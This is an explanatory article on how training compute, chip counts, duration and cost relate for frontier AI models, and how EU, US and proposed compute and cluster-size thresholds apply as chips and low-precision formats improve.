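# Hardware price-performance and the cluster size needed for frontier-scale AI training

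## How training compute, chips, time and money are related

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. It helps determine who can afford to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers train these models on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). One accelerator (or "chip") is far too slow, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster, a set of chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Clusters grew from the 800 GPUs used for a Google system in 2016 to the 16,384 that Meta used for its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (Rahman, 2024, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*).

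Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can detect large-scale AI development because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. Some legal thresholds therefore refer to the amount of computation in a training run, and others to the size of a cluster. As chips improve, a training run of a given size needs fewer of them, and the reduction can be calculated with simple multiplication and division.

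### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The two units are often confused because their abbreviations are so similar, but they differ as distance differs from speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which the same chip would need about 3,900 years to perform.

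Nobody needs to watch the hardware to estimate such a total. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the chips first run the model forwards to make a prediction, at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). They then run backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

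training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a text to one another, which grow in number as the text gets longer. The omission is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the rule with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. The rule gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, close to the detailed count of 4.06×10^25, even though about 5% of the training used very long texts.

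Mixture-of-experts models can cause a larger error. Each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give 6×10^25, eighteen times too much. A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9×10^24, close to the lower figure.

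### From operations to chips

The same total follows from the hardware side. Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each and by the duration of the run, and the result is the most that the cluster could have computed. No cluster achieves it. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some steps cannot begin until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, and Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models in practice. So:

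training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

The European Commission (2025) gives both this formula and the six-operations rule in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%. Rearranged, the hardware formula answers the question that matters most for cluster size:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration)

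Raising any term in the denominator lowers the number of chips needed. Doubling the peak speed per chip halves that number if utilisation stays the same. Doubling the training duration also halves it.

### A worked case: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published unusually full figures for this model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 3.79×10^25 FLOP, in line with the 3.8×10^25 that Meta reports. The cluster had up to 16,384 H100s, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the format that Meta's utilisation figures are based on.

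At peak, 16,384 of these chips would perform 1.62×10^19 FLOP/s. Meta's utilisation ranged from 38% to 43% over the stages of the run. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers about 6.5×10^18 FLOP/s and takes 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days, to perform 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is 26.7 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour).

Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 family lists 30.84 million chip-hours, about 16% more than the simple rule gives. That would take 78 days on all 16,384 chips. Part of the gap comes from operations that the simple rule omits. If Meta calculated its utilisation from the fuller count of 4.06×10^25 FLOP, the estimate rises to 28.5 million chip-hours. Lost time can account for the rest if useful training filled about 92% of the elapsed time; Meta says only that it filled more than 90%. In one 54-day period Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them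 unexpected, and a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart.

That fit may be less reliable than it looks. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that saving the model's state and recovering from failures reduce utilisation by only about 1%. Planned maintenance and slow restarts may have taken more time, or Meta's total may include training after the main run, since the model card defines it as all the GPU time required to train each model. Part of the run used only 8,192 chips, which makes the run longer but does not by itself change the chip-hours. Even so, an outsider using four public numbers can get within a sixth of Meta's own figure, well inside the Commission's margin.

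### What a run costs

For a developer who rents, the cost is chip-hours times the hourly price. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates a cost of $5.576 million for 2.788 million hours on H800s, a variant of the H100, at an assumed $2 an hour. At the same rate, Meta's 30.84 million hours would cost about $62 million. Rental prices change a lot, and the choice of price can matter more than the number of hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts about 2.5 million hours for DeepSeek-V3, close to the actual figure, but a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower hourly price.

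At a given hourly price, renting a thousand chips for a hundred days costs the same as renting ten thousand for ten days. A buyer, however, pays more for a larger cluster. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a price of $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100, so 16,384 of them would cost $410 million to $490 million before servers, networking and buildings. Buying half as many chips and running them for twice as long would halve that outlay.

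However, the buyer still owns the chips when the run ends. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only the value that the hardware loses during the run as the run's hardware cost. It assumes that the arrival of better chips reduces the value of existing ones to 72% after a year. By its formula, Meta's chip-hours use up about 7% of the chips' value, or $28 million to $34 million if one treats the chips as new. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, the paper estimates that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, and that the run consumed $40 million in hardware value and energy. A newcomer who must buy the hardware has to raise the $800 million, while the $40 million is closer to what the run costs a company that has other work for the chips afterwards.

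Electricity adds relatively little to the cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours use at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips themselves, or about $2 million at an illustrative ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff and experiments cost more. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of four well-known models, and that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. A figure such as DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers one successful run and excludes the trials that preceded it.

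### Fewer chips for longer

The training compute fixes only the product of chips and duration, so a developer can use fewer chips for longer. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 37,000 H100s to finish in 30 days, 6,200 in 180 days and 3,000 in a year. Utilisation need not fall on a smaller cluster. Meta got 43% from 8,192 chips and 41% from 16,384. The cluster must have enough chips to hold the model in memory, but thousands of H100s are well above that minimum.

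In practice, developers seem to do the reverse, choosing a training time of a couple of months and then finding enough chips to meet it. The table compares Llama with three smaller runs, whose chip counts and chip-hours come from *Buy versus Build an LLM*. The last column divides chip-hours by the number of chips, which assumes that every chip worked for the whole run.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP, six-operations rule) | Chips | Chip-hours | Days |
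|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.2×10^24 | 1,024 H100 | 1.38 million | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 2,048 H800 | 2.79 million | 57 |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3×10^24 | 4,096 H200 | 6 million | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 16,384 H100 | 30.84 million | 78 |

Training compute grows more than thirtyfold from the first row to the last, while training duration grows by less than 50%. Four runs are a small sample, but Erben and colleagues also give two to four months as the usual training time for leading models.

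*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives an economic reason to limit the length of a training run. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and can choose when to buy chips and start. With each week of waiting, the same money buys better hardware, but the developer has one week less to use it. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g per year, the two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years. A developer planning a longer run would get more computation by starting later. If only hardware improves, at the paper's rate of 0.28, the limit is about 3.6 years. Improvements in training methods also favor waiting, because the developer largely commits to a method at the start, and they lower the limit to 1.2 years. Growing budgets shorten it further, to six and a half months, or to about ten months if the developer can add new chips during the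 run.

Epoch AI has since updated the estimate of the limit to 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6 to 14. This is based on price-performance rising 1.35-fold a year and better methods cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. The training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and on that trend would reach the limit around 2027. After that, developers who want larger runs would need more or faster chips.

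It is doubtful that developers reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post that came out of a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, drew partly on correspondence with researchers, who said they did not generally plan runs for the most computation per dollar or think much about waiting for better hardware. Its author was more than 95% confident that the "Longest Training Run" model misdescribes past decisions, but still found its upper limits plausible. Developers also have simpler reasons to keep runs short. A company with a competitor about to release a model will not wait a year for training to finish, and one that rents chips can use more of them for less time at the same total cost.

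These pressures all apply to developers who want to be first, and matter much less to someone who wants to stay inconspicuous or would be content with last year's performance. Over nine months, a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 4,100 H100s, a quarter of Meta's cluster. With chips twice as fast, at the same utilisation, it needs about 2,050. The training compute is the same in every case, so a legal threshold based on training compute still applies. A threshold based on cluster size may not, and much depends on whether it counts chips or measures their combined speed. A longer run reduces both, while faster chips reduce only the number needed.

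That question takes the amount of computation as given. But better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so a training run that reaches that level can fall below either kind of threshold.

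## Rules that count training compute or cluster size

Model thresholds are based on the compute used to train a model, while cluster thresholds are based on a cluster's size or speed and can apply even if its owner trains nothing. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have model thresholds in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. No country appears to have a law in force that requires owners in general to report clusters above a given size. The United States came closest, with an executive order in 2023 and a proposed rule in 2024. Since November 2026 it has also had an export rule based on computing speed, but the rule covers only data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries.

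### Model thresholds

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it afterwards. A compute threshold also leaves out small companies and universities, which cannot afford the largest runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes these advantages but recommends using a threshold only to pick out models for closer examination. Training compute is a rough guide to danger. According to the article, improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of a fivefold increase in training compute, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase, at a much lower cost. Some specialised models also need very little compute. When researchers reversed the aim of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

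The EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, whereas published estimates usually cover only the main training run. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3×10^24, is below it. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new act of parliament. Its guidelines also use a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties such as technical documentation.

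The American threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The EU threshold covered leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The American one is higher because it was aimed at future models. It was about five times the compute of GPT-4 and, when the article appeared, higher than that of any known model. It entered US policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and California adopted it in SB 53, in force since January 2026. SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original run, and it requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

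An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour but only $98 million at $1.40. A fall in rental prices could therefore have taken the same run out of the bill's scope.

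### The American cluster line

Executive Order 14110 also directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The order supplied an interim definition for the department to use until it wrote its own. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre and networked at over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and if the cluster had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

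The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a lasting rule in September 2024. The text in the Federal Register (2024) applied to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone else located in the country. They would have had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report a cluster that met this definition:

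- its machines are "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of more than 300 Gbit/s;
- its theoretical maximum exceeds 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity".

Machines are transitively connected if a chain of links joins them, so two servers can belong to the same cluster without a direct cable between them. The theoretical maximum is the sum of the chips' peak speeds, so an owner can calculate it from a list of purchases without knowing the utilisation of any training run. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 4×10^19 FLOP/s and take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

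Sparsity lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia advertises twice the normal speed with sparsity, so leaving it out prevents a cluster's speed from being counted as double. A note to the rule says that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the six-operations rule, which removes another possible factor-of-two discrepancy.

Even so, the definition doesn't specify a number format, and chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. The definition also doesn't specify where to measure the network speed. A server with eight 100 Gbit/s links is above 300 Gbit/s if the owner adds the links together, but below it if each link counts separately.

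Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the proposal raised the networking threshold from the order's 100 Gbit/s. This narrowed the rule by excluding clusters with slower links, but the proposal also widened it by dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. The bureau explained neither change, though it invited comments on the thresholds.

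Owners would have notified the bureau every quarter of anything planned for the next six months, so a company would have had to report a large cluster before acquiring it. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to reply. A company with nothing left to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. According to Mayer Brown, failing to comply could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for the owner of a cluster whose H100s alone would cost more than $2.5 billion.

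The bureau expected "between zero and 15" companies to exceed the rule's model and cluster thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. It also expected to revise the thresholds as technology advanced, which could keep the number of reporting companies from growing too much.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter for national defence. The bureau argued that the government needed to know how many companies were developing powerful models, planned to develop them, or had the hardware to do so. The last group is the reason for a cluster threshold, because a model threshold does not cover a company that owns the hardware but has no plans for a large run. Yet the questions the bureau listed were mainly about models, including the security of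 training, the ownership of the trained parameters, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The list did not mention a cluster's location or speed, although the order required both. The list was open-ended, so the bureau could have added them.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A second order required officials to review everything done under the first, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy. The bureau never finalised the cluster rule. The rule's authority came from the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could propose it again without a new executive order, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

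### Identifying cloud customers

A developer that rents chips may have no cluster of its own to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, proposed in January 2024, would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any transaction that they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. A provider could not have avoided the duty to report by deliberately ignoring what a customer was doing.

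The proposal left the department to set the criteria for a "large AI model" later, and suggested that they might include training compute. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim test, under which the model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and be trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 definition. A customer who did the same training on a smaller cluster over a longer period would not have met that test.

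This proposal has not become law either. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025, and no final rule has followed. The duty to report AI training came from Biden's order, which has been revoked. The revocation did not remove the legal basis for the identity checks, which go back to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

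SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have created a similar duty under state law. It used almost the same definition of a cluster, including the 100 Gbit/s figure, and would have required operators to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

### The export rule of November 2026

For years, US export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014. Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre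 will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Export law calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That many H100s can perform 7.5×10^17 16-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. If a chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, its TPP is the same in both formats, so TPP depends much less on number format than a plain count of operations does.

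Splitting the chips between buildings may not avoid the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau adds up the computing of "linked data centers", facilities that share resources and balance work between them as one. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, is exempt.

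This is the closest thing to a cluster threshold in force in the United States, but it measures the computing that a data centre supplies to customers from the listed countries, whatever the size of the centre. An American company with 100,000 chips in Texas has nothing to report under it, and neither does a foreign data centre with no such customers.

Two other American attempts to limit chip exports by quantity have failed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let exporters send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a simplified procedure, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Exporters had to notify the government before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to a summary on JD Supra. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule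 formally rescinded it. A draft that followed the Diffusion Rule set its tiers by number of chips, and the lowest tier covered shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware. The Commerce Department withdrew that draft in March 2026.

### Stricter proposals

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban pretraining (the main training run) above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same peak speed as one H100 in a stated number format, so the registration threshold depends on speed rather than the number of chips. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold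 is about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 1/6,300 of the one in Biden's order.

Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost $400,000 to $480,000 at the prices given earlier. Many university departments and small companies would have to register, whereas the American rule aimed at no more than 15 companies. The ban would also cover models far smaller than today's largest. Olmo 3.1 32B, the smallest of the four runs compared earlier, took 1.2×10^24 FLOP and would be illegal. The two thresholds work together, because the largest unregistered cluster would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. They are this low because the agreement, which no government has adopted, is meant to stop anyone from training a powerful model in secret, while the American rule was meant to inform the government about leading developers.

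Proposals for domestic regulation can omit a cluster-size threshold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development, would limit how companies use the computing they have. One option would require them to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research with published results. Another would let them use only models that are at least nine months old to help develop new ones. Auditors inside each company would check compliance. This approach works for a few companies that the government already knows about. The group warns that an international agreement would also have to deal with "dark compute", hardware that nobody monitors, a problem that cluster registration addresses.

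### Lines by unit

| Unit | Line | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10^23 | European Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | In use |
| FLOP | 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, ban on pretraining | Proposal |
| FLOP | 10^25 | EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force |
| FLOP | 10^26 | California SB 53 | In force |
| FLOP | 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
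| FLOP | 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 Commerce proposal | Order revoked; rule never finalised |
| FLOP/s | 10^20 | Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 Commerce proposal | Order revoked; rule never finalised |
| FLOP/s × bits | 12 million TPP (7.5×10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits) | US export rule on remote access | In force |
| Chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues, registration | Proposal |
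| Chips | 1,000 GB300s | Draft US export rule, lowest tier | Withdrawn March 2026 |
| Dollars | $100 million training cost | California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 |
| Dollars | $500 million annual revenue | SB 53 and RAISE Act, larger developers | In force in California; January 1, 2027 in New York |
| Network speed | 100 Gbit/s | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked |
| Network speed | 300 Gbit/s | 2024 Commerce proposal | Never finalised |

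## Faster chips and lower-precision number formats

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the American model thresholds apply, would need about 93,000 A100s to finish in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, would cut that to about 7,200. Both figures assume 16-bit numbers. Rubin is almost nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers, so in theory about 830 chips could do the run. Real training gains much less from lower precision, and measured speeds suggest the run would need roughly 4,000 Rubin chips.

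### Why peak speed rises

Between the A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, the highest peak speed for training rose 112-fold, from 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers to 35,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Based on published specifications, the number of transistors rose roughly sixfold, 16-bit speed per transistor roughly doubled, and the change from 16 to 4 bits contributed a factor of almost nine.

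The A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, each on a single piece of silicon a little over 800 square millimetres in area. That is close to the largest piece that chipmaking machines can print, so Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, joins two such pieces in one package with 208 billion transistors. Rubin also joins two pieces, made with a finer process, and has 336 billion transistors, according to AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin Platform*. Of the sixfold increase since the A100, the second piece of silicon accounts for a factor of two and denser transistors for about three, but under a rule that counts chips, the whole package is one chip.

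Higher power draw probably explains some of the extra speed per transistor. The A100 draws up to 400 watts and the H100 up to 700, and one comparison in Nvidia's Rubin data sheet is based on 1,800 watts per chip.

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies grids of numbers and adds up the products. A general-purpose circuit needs separate instructions for each small step and uses much of its energy fetching instructions and numbers. A matrix circuit multiplies two small grids at once and uses each number several times. Rubin's general-purpose circuits perform 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while its matrix circuits perform 2,000 trillion in TF32, a format that occupies 32 bits but uses only 19 of them in the multiplication. Nvidia has built matrix circuits into its data-centre chips since 2017, so they explain more of the A100's speed than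 of the growth since then.

A chip calculates faster with shorter numbers because a multiplying circuit shrinks roughly with the square of the number of digits, and because the chip has fewer bits to move. Halving the length from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed on the H100. On Rubin it increases the speed by a factor of 4.4, which suggests that Nvidia gave much more of the chip to short formats. Shorter formats are not always faster, however. Rubin performs only 250 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, a seventieth of its speed on 8-bit floating-point numbers.

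Nvidia has a commercial reason to favor lower-precision formats, since they also suit running trained models for customers. ServeTheHome reports that in a talk at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, Nvidia ranked output per watt and reliability above raw speed, because those two determine how much revenue a data centre earns.

### The same run on five chips

The table shows how many chips it takes to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Speeds are Nvidia's data-sheet figures without sparsity, in PFLOP/s (thousands of trillions of operations per second).

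| Chip | Peak speed at 16 / 8 / 4 bits (PFLOP/s) | Chips needed, 16-bit | Chips needed, 8-bit | Chips needed, 4-bit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.312 / – / – | 93,000 | – | – | No longer sold new in quantity |
| H100 (2022) | 0.989 / 1.98 / – | 29,000 | 14,600 | – | Few new sales |
| B200 (2024) | 2.25 / 4.5 / 9 | 12,900 | 6,400 | 3,200 | Shipping |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.5 / 5 / 15 | 11,600 | 5,800 | 1,900 | Shipping |
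| Rubin (2026) | 4 / 17.5 / 35 | 7,200 | 1,700 | 830 | Shipping |

The B200 and GB300 belong to the Blackwell generation. The B200 figures are for eight-chip servers. Nvidia also sells the chip in racks of 72 under the name GB200, where it runs slightly faster.

Epoch AI's sales data include no A100s after 2023. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $32 billion on GB300s and $15.5 billion on GB200s, but only $0.6 billion on H100s and the closely related H200s. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Rubin systems had shipped. The systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

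Nvidia's headline speed for Rubin is higher than the one in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives 50 PFLOP/s for running models and 35 for training them. According to a footnote in the data sheet, the 50 PFLOP/s figure includes sparsity. The reporting rule proposed in 2024 excluded sparsity, so 35 PFLOP/s is the relevant figure.

The columns for lower-precision formats assume that utilisation stays at 40% as peak speed rises. This is optimistic, because only some of the work in a training run can use them.

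### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

A number in BF16, the usual 16-bit training format, has one bit for its sign, eight for its approximate size and seven for its digits. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has one bit for the sign, two for the size and one for the digits. Its only non-negative values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Many of the numbers in a neural network are far smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero.

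Training software avoids this by storing a shared scale factor for each block of 16 numbers. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. With a scale factor of 0.005, it becomes 6, the largest value available. Another number in the block, 0.012, becomes 2.4, which the software must round to 2 or 3. Rounding to 2 turns 0.012 into 0.010, an error of 17%.

Errors of that size are tolerable when the chip adds up thousands of products and the errors partly cancel out, but they do not cancel if the rounding always goes the same way. Some methods therefore round up or down at random, so that 2.4 becomes 3 40% of the time and 2 otherwise, which is right on average. Another method mixes the numbers in a block before rounding, so that one unusually large value does not force all the others towards zero.

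Parameters must be stored with more precision than matrix multiplication needs. A single training step may change a parameter by less than one part in a thousand, which is too small a change for a 4-bit number to record. Developers therefore keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and use lower-precision formats mainly for matrix multiplication, so a "4-bit" training run uses a mix of formats.

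DeepSeek showed at the end of 2024 that 8-bit training could work for a large model, DeepSeek-V3. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher-precision formats. DeepSeek's technical report describes tests on smaller models in which 8-bit training changed the loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

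Nvidia extended low-precision training to 4 bits in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit version's for most of the run, and the gap widened to about 1.5% near the end. The two versions had similar accuracy on most tests.

Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained two models on a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The loss was less than 1.2% higher for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With Nvidia's 2025 method, these increases were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger.

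In these runs, the last 15% of the network stayed in 16-bit numbers. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens and failed. They also found that weaker methods often looked better at first, and that the ranking of methods did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens. A developer therefore cannot rely on a short trial to show that a 4-bit method will work in a long run.

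Some models may tolerate 4-bit training better than others. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose developers used 4-bit training for about 4.5 trillion tokens, without exempting the first or last layers. They then switched to 16-bit numbers for the rest of the planned 6 trillion. The model's unusual design keeps its internal values within a narrow range, which may have helped.

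Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so even a 1% gap in loss matters. In early studies of language models, doubling the compute reduced the loss by about 3.4%. At that rate, closing a 1% gap takes about 22% more compute, and probably more for today's largest models, where each doubling achieves less. Four-bit chips can perform a fixed number of operations much faster, but training in four bits takes more operations to reach the same capability, which offsets some of the gain. The six-operations rule does not account for this difference, and a run of 10^26 operations counts the same towards a model threshold in any format.

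### Speeds on real systems

Lower precision speeds up the whole training run much less than it speeds up the multiplications. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that 4-bit training was about 20% faster than 16-bit training, although Blackwell chips are nominally four to six times as fast with 4-bit numbers. That would happen if only about a fifth of the 16-bit training time went to work that got the full speedup. Converting numbers between formats takes time, as does everything that stays in 16 bits. Larger models usually spend a larger share of their training time on big matrix multiplications, so they may gain more.

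DeepSeek-V3's original training run averaged about 1,475 tokens per second on each H800. At six operations per active parameter per token, this is about 330 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 33% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers and got more from each H100, about 400 trillion FLOP/s. DeepSeek-V3's design and the H800's slower links made communication between chips harder, and the 8-bit format did not fully make up for this.

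In June 2026, Nvidia reported 6,338 tokens per second per chip for the same model on GB300s. This is 4.3 times the H800 figure, while the data sheets show a gain of only 2.5 times for 8-bit numbers. Better software explains part of the difference. In three months, Nvidia's engineers had made the GB300 about 1.3 times as fast on this model without changing the hardware, partly by moving more of the calculation from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and by overlapping communication with computation. If they could sustain the benchmark speed throughout, about 480 GB300s could repeat DeepSeek's run in the same 57 days, instead of 2,048 H800s.

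Standardised tests give a cleaner comparison because each test fixes the model and the quality it must reach. *MLPerf Training*, a set of such tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to that quality. The tests last only minutes because the target is far short of a finished model. The table shows selected results from three rounds. Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes.

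| Round | Model | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | 51,200 |
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | 57,900 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 Blackwell | 2.02 | 16,500 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
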